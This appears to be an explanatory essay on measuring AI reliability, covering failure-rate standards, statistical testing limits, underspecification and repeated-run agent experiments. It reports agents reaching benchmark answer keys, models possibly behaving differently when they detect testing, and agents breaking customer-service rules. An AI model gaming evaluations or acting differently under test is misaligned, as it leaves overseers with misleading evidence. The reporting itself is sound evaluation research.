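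Better displays don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewing an agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A redesigned interface that spelled out the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

Reviewers are also scarce. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a company's capacity for review doesn't grow because its agents produce more code. One response is to have people check only the doubtful answers. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

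(share accepted × accuracy on those) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate).

A company that wants 95% of all its answers to be right might accept 70% of them unchecked. If 97% of those are right, its reviewers must get at least 90% of the rest right.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, applied this calculation to AI agents that audit patient records, answering questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Two of the agents were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of the first agent's answers and 29.6% of the second's, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have picked the agent that needed more review. The second agent's stated confidence was evidently a better guide to which answers people should check.

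This approach sends reviewers the cases that are hardest for the AI, so a success rate measured on ordinary cases may be too optimistic. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's answers made people much more accurate where the model was right but didn't meaningfully help on the 76 questions where it was wrong, and people adopted the wrong answers more often than not. In an earlier fact-checking experiment, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing reviewers the evidence an AI had gathered, but not its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the verdict was right and didn't lower it where the verdict was wrong.

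### Failure rates in safety-critical industries

Engineers in aviation, car-making and industrial control had to decide how much failure to tolerate long before machine learning. Many of their standards use safety integrity levels, which are bands of tolerable failure rates that get stricter as the consequences get worse. Lohn lists the levels in IEC 61508, a cross-industry standard that counts only dangerous failures. For a system that acts only occasionally, the lowest level allows roughly one failure in 10 uses, and the highest allows one in 10,000. For a system that runs continuously, the levels range from one failure in 100,000 hours to one in 100 million hours.

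Carmakers choose a level by grading how severe the injuries could be, how likely the situation is, and whether the driver can control it. A life-threatening failure in a common situation gets the strictest level, D, if the driver can do little about it. If the driver can easily cope, it gets level B, which tolerates about ten times as many failures. Lohn notes that as cars take over more of the driving, drivers will be less able to step in, so some parts will move to stricter levels.

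The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, ties the allowed probability of a failure to its effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these approximate limits:

| Severity | Effect on passengers | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
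| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways and divided that rate equally among them, which gave one per billion hours. The limit therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, and the FAA says it isn't a target for the accident rate.

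Meeting the numerical requirement is not enough. A single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, so designers need backups, and the FAA warns them not to assume that the backups will fail independently. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew errors. A manufacturer can count on the pilots to correct a fault only after verifying that a warning will appear, that the pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond in time. The programmers who missed hidden defects had no warning, so relying on pilots in the same way would not meet the first of these conditions.

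### Lohn's comparison with AI

Lohn compared these levels with the best AI results of 2020. The leading image classifiers picked the right label for a photograph somewhat under 90% of the time, and included it in their top five guesses somewhat under 100% of the time. By either measure they failed more than once in 100 uses, a rate acceptable only at the lowest safety integrity level.

Continuous use requires far greater accuracy. A camera system that classifies ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour. The most lenient numerical limit in aviation is one failure in 1,000 hours. To meet it, the system could misclassify only one image in 36 million, an accuracy of about 99.999997%. Lohn concluded that reliability was a more immediate problem for AI than testing, because failure rates were orders of magnitude too high even on familiar inputs.

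The comparison is somewhat harsh. Mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as an error on an image benchmark but would rarely endanger anyone. A car that misreads one frame gets another a tenth of a second later. Lohn points out that engineers can build a reliable system from less reliable parts, and that the classifiers already beat people at the same task. His figure is best taken as the requirement for a classifier with no backup, in a job where every wrong label is dangerous.

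He also questioned the common description of AI as brittle, working well within certain limits and breaking abruptly outside them. He took 1,000 photographs and degraded them in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkness and patches that hid part of the picture, each at ten strengths. Five standard neural networks mostly lost accuracy gradually as the damage increased. Many small patches, which resemble falling snow, did more harm than one large patch covering the same area, and the networks least affected by changes in brightness weren't the ones least affected by noise.

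In published results, the speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 got 3.1% of words wrong on one set of clearly read news text, where people got 5.0% wrong. With Indian accents, its error rate was 22.9%, compared with 22.2% for people. With real background noise, it was 21.6%, compared with 11.8% for people.

A gradual decline in accuracy helps whoever certifies a system, because they can measure accuracy in light and heavy snow and weight the results by how often each occurs. It is less reassuring to someone relying on a single answer, because each photograph is labeled either correctly or incorrectly, and the smooth curve averages many abrupt failures that happen at different points. Lohn's experiment also degraded the photographs without changing their correct labels, so it has little bearing on failures like Instacart's, where the same evidence about a product came to mean something different.

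### Error rates since 2020

AI systems now do much harder work than labelling photographs, so no single number shows how far error rates have fallen. On tasks that stayed the same, they have often fallen a lot. For example, GPT-3's successors mostly avoid the everyday blunders it made. But people also give better systems harder jobs, where error rates start high again. The two auditing agents that Chatrath and colleagues studied were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Rabanser and colleagues found that 24 months of new models brought only small gains in reliability, even as accuracy rose.

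Easy questions better show the lowest error rates that general-purpose models reach. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* still got 2% to 4% of the questions wrong on a single try. If every one of those errors were dangerous, the rate would have to fall by a factor of 200 to 400 to meet the strictest safety integrity level for occasional use, and confirming that drop would take tens of thousands of test cases.

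Many uses need far less accuracy than that. Under the break-even rule, acting on unchecked answers with a 2% error rate is worthwhile as long as a wrong answer does less than 49 times as much harm as a right one does good. At a 4% error rate, the limit is 24 times. For the auditing agents it is about 2.6 times, and few hospitals would consider that a realistic estimate of the harm from a missed kidney injury.

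## What a test result can and cannot establish

A system can pass every test and still fail too often to be safe, because a short test easily misses a rare failure. How much a test with no failures rules out depends mainly on the number of cases tested.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases, and each test case is an independent random draw from the cases it will meet in use. The chance that it passes all of n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes, a tester can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean result unlikely, and the usual cut-off for "unlikely" is 5%. The largest p that the tester cannot reject satisfies

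(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.3%. A system that fails on 0.3% of cases would pass all 1,000 tests about one time in twenty.

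| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

The strictest safety integrity level for occasional use allows one dangerous failure in 10,000 uses, and confirming it takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Confirming the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without one.

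The bound is a worst case, and the true failure rate may be far lower. But a record without failures is a weak basis for prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that after n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about 50%. For separate tests, if every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance of n more passes after n passes is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is just over half when n is large.

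A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so confirming that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 would take about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000. Running the extra tests is feasible if the developers leave the system unchanged, but fixing the fault makes it a different system, so strictly the count starts again.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long this kind of testing would take for aircraft software. If the required probability of failure is one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the software must run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once,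 the average wait would be 114 years.

Developers normally find faults, fix them and test again, so Butler and Finelli also considered whether a tester could extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough. But each fault would be rarer than the one before, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

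Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a day but a tester can run ten a second, the expected test time for the same target drops to 1.3 years. Many AI systems are closer to this case than to flight control, since a model can answer 30,000 stored questions far faster than real users would ask them. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If an expert needs five minutes per answer, checking 30,000 answers takes 2,500 hours.

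In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) found that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to provide clear statistical evidence of their safety. The rule of three roughly reproduces the lower figure. Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate on American roads at a little over 10 per billion miles, so a fleet would have to drive almost 300 million miles without a fatal accident to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would take about 11 years to drive that far.

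Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. Suppose a fleet's true rate is 8 fatal accidents per billion miles, and the rate for human drivers is 10. Over 5.4 billion miles, the fleet would have about 43 fatal accidents and human drivers about 54. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance only from around that distance onward.

Even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety, Paddock said, according to Automotive Fleet. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a reply to the RAND study, the engineer Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because crashes are much more common. By his reading of RAND's graph, one million miles, which a hundred cars could drive in a year, would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the cars crash no more often than people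 do.

Bishop's idea makes the test feasible, but it works only if crashes are a good guide to deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal. These protect only the people inside the car, so a fleet with few crashes could still kill many people if its cars typically crashed by hitting pedestrians they had failed to detect. Thomas (2016) replied in the same discussion that the million miles would also have to cover the same range and frequency of conditions that human drivers meet.

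### Tests at one hospital, patients at another

Thomas's condition applies to every use of the rule of three, and it is hard to meet. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that testers must know how often each situation arises in use, sample situations in those proportions and reproduce the real environment. Trying the system out "randomly" does not achieve this.

In *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (2022), Wu, Wu and colleagues describe an experiment from their 2021 study that shows what can go wrong. They used a leading neural-network design for reading chest X-rays to train three models to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Each model was trained on patients from a different hospital: the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, Stanford, and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They then tested each model on patients from all three.

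Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021) reports that performance dropped substantially when a model was tested on another hospital's patients. The model from Stanford was almost 10 percent less accurate at two other sites. A thousand tests without a failure at Stanford would have supported a bound on the model's failure rate for patients there, but not for patients in Boston.

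The loss in performance differed by race. Wu and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung than to one without. Among the Boston patients, the AUC gap between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the model trained in Boston, but 0.043 and 0.109 for the two trained elsewhere.

Wu and colleagues attribute the drops to differences in patient demographics. Hospitals also differ in equipment, technicians' habits and how they store images, so demographics may be only part of the cause. The researchers also tested their own models rather than commercial products.

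Products on sale often had little publicly documented testing of this kind. Wu and colleagues examined the records of 130 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2015 and 2020. For 93 of them, the public record did not show whether anyone had tested the device at more than one site. Among the devices with a reported sample size, the median was 300. A device that made no errors on 300 patients could still have a true failure rate close to 1%.

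Developers tested 126 of the 130 devices only on past cases. Such a test can measure the model's performance, but it can't show how doctors use its output. Wu and colleagues give the example of doctors who rely on a device for the main diagnosis when its makers intended it only as support.

### Failures that come in clusters

The rule of three also assumes that test cases fail independently. The 544 prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* come in families of four close variants. If a model passed them all, the rule would put its failure rate below 0.55%. But if the four variants in a family always pass or fail together, the test has only 136 independent cases, and the bound rises to 2.2%.

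In general, n cases in groups of m carry about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent cases, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With ρ = 0.5, the 544 prompts are worth about 218, and the bound is 1.4%. Unfortunately, a clean test contains no failures from which to estimate ρ, so the tester has to judge it from other evidence.

Failures also cluster in real use. A disengagement occurs when a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed records of disengagements on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. If disengagements were independent and followed a steady trend, the variance of the monthly counts would be about equal to their expected value. The variance was twice the expected value for Waymo and three times the expected value for Pony AI.

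Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but when Pan and colleagues widened the margin of error to allow for the extra variation, they could no longer distinguish that trend from no change. Pony AI's improvement was still distinguishable from no change after the same correction.

### Tests of a system that has since changed

A test result describes the version that the tester ran. Pan and colleagues count a new model, prompt, policy, tool or workflow as a change to an AI agent, and recommend retesting the parts it affects.

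Retesting is a serious burden when a product changes often. If confirming the required failure rate takes 30,000 cases, a developer who updates the model every month needs 360,000 cases a year. The developer could reuse the same cases to save money, but anyone who keeps adjusting a system until it passes a fixed set of cases will gradually fit it to that set. Retesting is even harder for a system that keeps learning in use. Pan and colleagues propose treating every change such a system retains as a repair, with a new version number and new tests.

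### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Training a model again with the same design and the same data may not produce an equivalent system, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-back data. Developers can't use the test score to choose between these models, so arbitrary details of training determine which one they get.

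Two epidemic models can fit the same early data but forecast very different peaks. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data reveal this growth rate but not β and D separately. If the rate is 0.2 per day, one model might have D = 1 and β = 1.2, and another D = 20 and β = 0.25. The standard equations give a peak of about 1.5% of the population infected at once for the first model and about 48% for the second. More early data would not help anyone choose between them.

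Neural networks have millions or billions of parameters, so they can fit the same data in many more ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the initial parameters and the other chance elements of training. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs and on damaged versions of them.

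| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies scored almost the same on the ordinary test, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the damaged photographs, so choosing the copy that did best on the ordinary test would not have helped.

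The averages matter as much as the spread. Every copy lost more than 50 points on pixelated photographs, so even the best of the 50 classified them poorly. Distribution shift caused most of this loss, and underspecification made its size uncertain. A larger network, trained on far more images, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, but its copies still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

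The medical results are closer to the choices developers face. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The copies' AUC varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic using that camera could therefore get trustworthy probabilities from one copy and misleading ones from the other, and it could not tell which was which from the standard test. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for ResNet-50 because only 287 photographs came from the new camera.

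The researchers found the same problem in language models. They trained BERT, a Google model from 2018, five times from scratch, and adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models all agreed well with human ratings, but some relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about jobs, for example by giving "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking" different scores for similarity to a sentence about a doctor. Across the models, the correlation between these gender associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

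D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data favour models that rely on the wrong feature. They cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Any model that scored as well as possible on those data would have used the marks, so every copy would share the fault. The remedy is different data. With an underspecified model, a suitable copy may already exist, but the developers need an additional test to find it. They can write that test only for a behaviour they have thought of, such as coping with a new camera.

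### Leaked questions and wrong answer keys

Current language models learn from so much text that published test questions easily end up in their training data, as some did with GPT-3. Suppose a model is right on 70% of new questions and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. Its score will be

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%.

The extra six points are no evidence of how well the model will answer a user's question. The same leak does much more harm to a rare-failure test, because the model is certain to pass each memorised case and that case still counts towards n.

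The labels used to score a model can also be wrong. Many public chest X-ray collections get their labels from software that reads the radiologists' written reports. One report from the Boston hospital mentioned pneumonia only to say it was absent, but the software still labelled the X-ray as showing pneumonia. Two radiologists who checked samples of the Boston and Stanford labels disagreed substantially with the labels. Differences in labelling could therefore explain some of the drop in performance between hospitals in the pneumothorax experiment, although they wouldn't easily explain why the racial gap depended on where a model was trained.

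Errors in an answer key matter most for very good models. If 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%. A model that scores 99.5% must have matched some of the wrong answers, which may mean it learned them from a leaked copy. If a tester runs 30,000 cases with the same key to confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000, a flawless model will appear to fail about 600 of them. Experts would have to check each of those by hand, and they would still miss the cases where the model gave the same wrong answer as the key.

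Checking only an agent's final result is not enough. Pan and colleagues note that an agent can reach a correct answer after taking unsafe actions, so testers should also record whether it stayed within its permissions. Some current models can also recognise that they are being tested. If a model behaves differently when it does, its test results are not reliable evidence of how it will behave in use.

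### Confidence from knowing the design

Testing can't confirm a failure rate of one in a billion, but Bloomfield and Rushby write that aircraft can still be certified because engineers don't rely on testing alone. They work out what could go wrong, write requirements that prevent it, and check that the design meets the requirements and that the program matches the design. They aim to become confident that the system contains no serious faults, because a program without faults will not fail however long it runs.

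Engineers can conclude much more from a feasible amount of testing if they are already confident that the system has no faults. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers are 95% sure that a system is free of faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing. They can expect it to run for about another 10n hours without failing. If they knew nothing about the design, the chance of that would be only about one in eleven.

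The system can fail only if it is faulty, and the engineers' study of the design left a 5% chance of that. A faulty system that fails often would probably have failed during the test, and one that fails rarely will probably last through most of the next period too. In the worst case, which lies between these, the chance of a failure in the 10n hours after a failure-free test of n hours is about 3.6%. Nearly all of the confidence comes from the study of the design, since even without the test the chance of a failure could not have been more than 5%.

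The argument depends on the 95% figure, which Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently justify for a neural network. Training sets the network's parameters by trial and error, so engineers have no chain of reasons from the requirements to the parameters that they could check. Some methods can prove that a network's output is stable under small changes to its input, but they work only for relatively simple networks, and a stable output can still be wrong. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this well short of the understanding they require.

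### Confidence from long operation

A natural reply is that widespread use of a system soon produces more evidence than any laboratory could. A service with a million uses a day reaches 30,000 uses in about 45 minutes and three billion in a little over eight years. The cases also come from actual use, which removes the hardest problem in designing a test.

Running a system provides this evidence only if someone notices the failures. Instacart's shoppers report missing items, but few of PULSE's users could have spotted a wrong face. The system must also stay the same while the evidence builds up, and its users must be able to tolerate the failures that occur in the meantime.

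For dangerous systems, Bloomfield and Rushby describe building evidence in stages, which they call bootstrapping. A new type of aircraft might fly 100,000 hours in total in its first year. With the tenfold gain from knowing the design, 10,000 hours of testing can cover that. If the first year passes without a failure, its record helps to justify the second, when more aircraft are flying.

Philip Koopman, whom Bloomfield and Rushby cite, objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. If a fleet's total hours double every year, each new year contains as many hours as all previous years combined, so by the 50% rule a clean record alone gives only an even chance of getting through the year without a failure. Koopman accepts the method when operators start with well-founded confidence in the design. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users still face a higher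 estimated risk than later ones, but argue that this is acceptable because even the early risk is tolerable.

Operation can also reveal faults to fix if failures are reported and investigated, as they are in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and fixing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. This is less reassuring for a neural network, where the repair may be another round of training. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that retraining could also change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

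Earlier writers on conventional software also disagreed about the limits of quantifying reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but that doing so will probably not be practical in all cases. The two positions are compatible if the reliability target is modest.

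Testing or a monitored period of use can be enough to establish a failure rate of around one in 1,000, provided the cases are representative and the failures do little harm. Most grocery forecasts and drafting tools fall in this range. For a rate of around one in a million, Bloomfield and Rushby would combine operating experience and statistical tests with some analysis of the design. At one in a billion, they consider understanding the design essential, and a long record without failures can only supplement it.

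A neural network that must meet the strictest level therefore can't do so by either method alone. Bloomfield and Rushby propose making safety depend on a simpler system. If a neural network steers a drone, for example, a conventional navigation system can override the network whenever the drone is about to leave its permitted airspace, and engineers can examine the navigation system's design in the ordinary way.

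## Controlled experiments on the reliability of current models

Most benchmarks run each task once, so the score doesn't measure whether a model would succeed on a second attempt. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the first-run scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, had overlapping margins of error. When the researchers repeated the 25 solvable tasks, Astra solved all 25 in all three runs, but Sol solved only 16 of them every time. The researchers had also found two gaps between older and newer model versions, but only one reappeared when they collected the data again.

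Experiments on reliability therefore repeat each task. Some also reword it, interfere with the model's tools, or have ordinary people use the model.

### The Princeton experiment

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, running code or reading files, and each has one short correct answer. People typically get over 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer, and a program checks whether the booking database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

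The researchers planned to run every task five times unchanged. They then ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with faults in the agent's tools, and with data in a different format. After each task, they had the agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used another model, GPT-4o, to check the logs for broken rules.

They set the temperature to zero for every model that allowed it. GPT-3 gave Nabla's testers the same answer every time at that setting, but current models' answers can still vary. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the number of requests a server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks. For an agent, one different word early on can lead to a different search and a different answer.

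The researchers also found that agents could access the GAIA answers. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, the answers were in a file the agents could open, some file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went directly to online copies of the answers. The team fixed all three problems before the final results.

### How the consistency score works

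For each task, let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The consistency score is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)².

A task scores 1 if the agent always passes it or always fails it, because 1² and (−1)² are both 1. A task that the agent passes half the time scores 0.

Suppose two agents each have 80% accuracy on ten tasks. One always passes eight of them and always fails the other two, so its score is 1. The other passes each task 80% of the time, so its score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

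A small number of runs makes agents look more consistent than they are. In five runs, the second agent would by luck pass about a third of the tasks every time, and its expected score would be 0.49. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. An early version of the paper made agents look less consistent than they are because its formula gave a zero to every task with mixed results, until several readers pointed out the mistake.

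### Small gains in consistency

The dashboard has separate pages for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the airline tasks. Higher is better for every measure in the table.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
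| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Accuracy almost quadrupled in two years, while consistency rose by 0.07, which represents roughly two of the 26 tasks. The figures fit three runs of each task, not the five in the paper's plan. For example, 79.5% is 62 of 78 runs. With three runs, any task with mixed results scores 1/9 for consistency. GPT-5.5's score then means that 5 tasks had mixed results, compared with 6 for GPT-5.2 and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku. A difference of one or two tasks could easily be chance.

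By the same arithmetic, Claude 3 Haiku solved at most 3 of the 26 tasks on every run and GPT-5.5 solved at least 18, a large improvement that the consistency score does not reflect.

On GAIA, consistency seems largely unrelated to accuracy. The dashboard's *Consistency on GAIA* page includes one agent with 20.0% accuracy and a consistency of 0.72, and another with 74.7% accuracy and 0.64 consistency. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task, so their runs differ more. Another likely reason is that weak models fail many tasks every time, which the formula counts as perfect consistency. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, failed at least 16 of the airline tasks on every run.

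On the way to an answer, agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their cost and effort also varied between runs. On GAIA, a typical score for consistency of cost and effort was 0.68, which corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly 40% of the average.

### Reworded instructions and faulty tools

The robustness score is the accuracy after a change divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.87 because rewording the airline customers' requests cut its accuracy from 60% to about 53%. Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents scored between 0.76 and 0.96.

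Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA, where several models lost a lot of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline request allows only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading often does no harm. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the model to run a different web search, and later steps build on the results.

GPT-4o wrote the new wordings, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, and they weren't always equivalent to the originals. In one example from the paper, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Rewordings like this would make agents look more robust than they are.

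Most agents lost little or no accuracy when their tools developed faults. The researchers found it counterintuitive that agents could cope with technical failures but not with a change of phrasing. However, the fault test may have been easier. The software introduced a fault in 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so the agent saw an error in only about 2% of its calls. A tool that stayed broken for an hour would be a much harder test.

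Format changes, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", also had little effect on most agents. Rabanser and colleagues say that their tests cover only some of the changes that agents encounter in use.

### Whether agents know when they are wrong

The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.33, an average gap of 67 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.89, an average gap of 11 points.

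Rabanser and colleagues take the general improvement in calibration as a sign that developers have trained models to be less overconfident. For the three agents in the table, a simpler explanation may be that their accuracy rose while their confidence hardly changed. The paper describes all the agents as severely overconfident on the airline tasks. If an agent is always overconfident, its average confidence is its accuracy plus the calibration gap, which gives about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku, 88% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for GPT-5.5. An agent that reported 90% confidence after every task would also become better calibrated as its accuracy rose towards 90%, even if it could not tell which tasks it had failed.

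This doesn't explain every model's results. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident, so its developer had evidently changed more than its accuracy.

Discrimination is a better test of whether confidence is useful for a particular task. The score is the chance that an agent gave higher confidence to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.41, so it tended to be more confident when it had failed. GPT-5.5 did substantially better, scoring 0.72, but discrimination has barely improved on GAIA, and some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

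Keeping only the answers with the highest confidence raised accuracy on the airline tasks for just two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and only modestly. An airline that used the other models' confidence to decide which requests to pass to staff would have done about as well by choosing at random.

### Broken rules and their severity

Rule-following improved most clearly. The airline agents had to check a customer's identity, charge and refund the right amounts, and make no changes without permission. Based on their compliance scores, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 50 of 78 runs, GPT-5.2 in 4 and GPT-5.5 in 5. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund.

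It's less clear that the remaining violations are mild. The paper describes most as low to moderate in severity. GPT-4o graded each violation, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, and the severity score is 1 minus the average weight. GPT-5.5's score of 0.40 therefore means an average weight of 0.60, which is worse than medium. Nine of the 15 agents on the dashboard score below 0.5. However, GPT-5.5 had only five runs to grade, so its average could have been quite different if GPT-4o had graded one of them differently.

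Rabanser and colleagues list their reliance on an AI judge as a limitation. They also used only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and other software might give different results. A temperature of zero may make some agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. No one in the experiment deliberately tried to mislead the agents.

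### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* tests single answers instead of long tasks. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but only 86% consistently. They could all solve every family of questions at least some of the time, so their errors came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The gap between what a model solved at least once and what it solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The weakest model was consistently right on fewer than one family in five.

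In one question, the models are given a picture of coffee mugs and have to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, they are given a picture of a neon sign and have to name the colour of the third letter of each word. Mistakes in reading pictures made up 73% of all wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text, probably because reasoning can't recover a detail that the model misread at the start.

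The results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. An original question was included in the exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. The researchers were measuring how dependable models are at their known weak points, and they took their categories from mistakes people had shared on social media. Everyday questions would include many more that no current model gets wrong.

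Some experienced users of the newest models describe a different kind of weakness on harder work. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick writes that the weaknesses of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. This also makes it harder to warn new users about them. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted.

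### When people use the model

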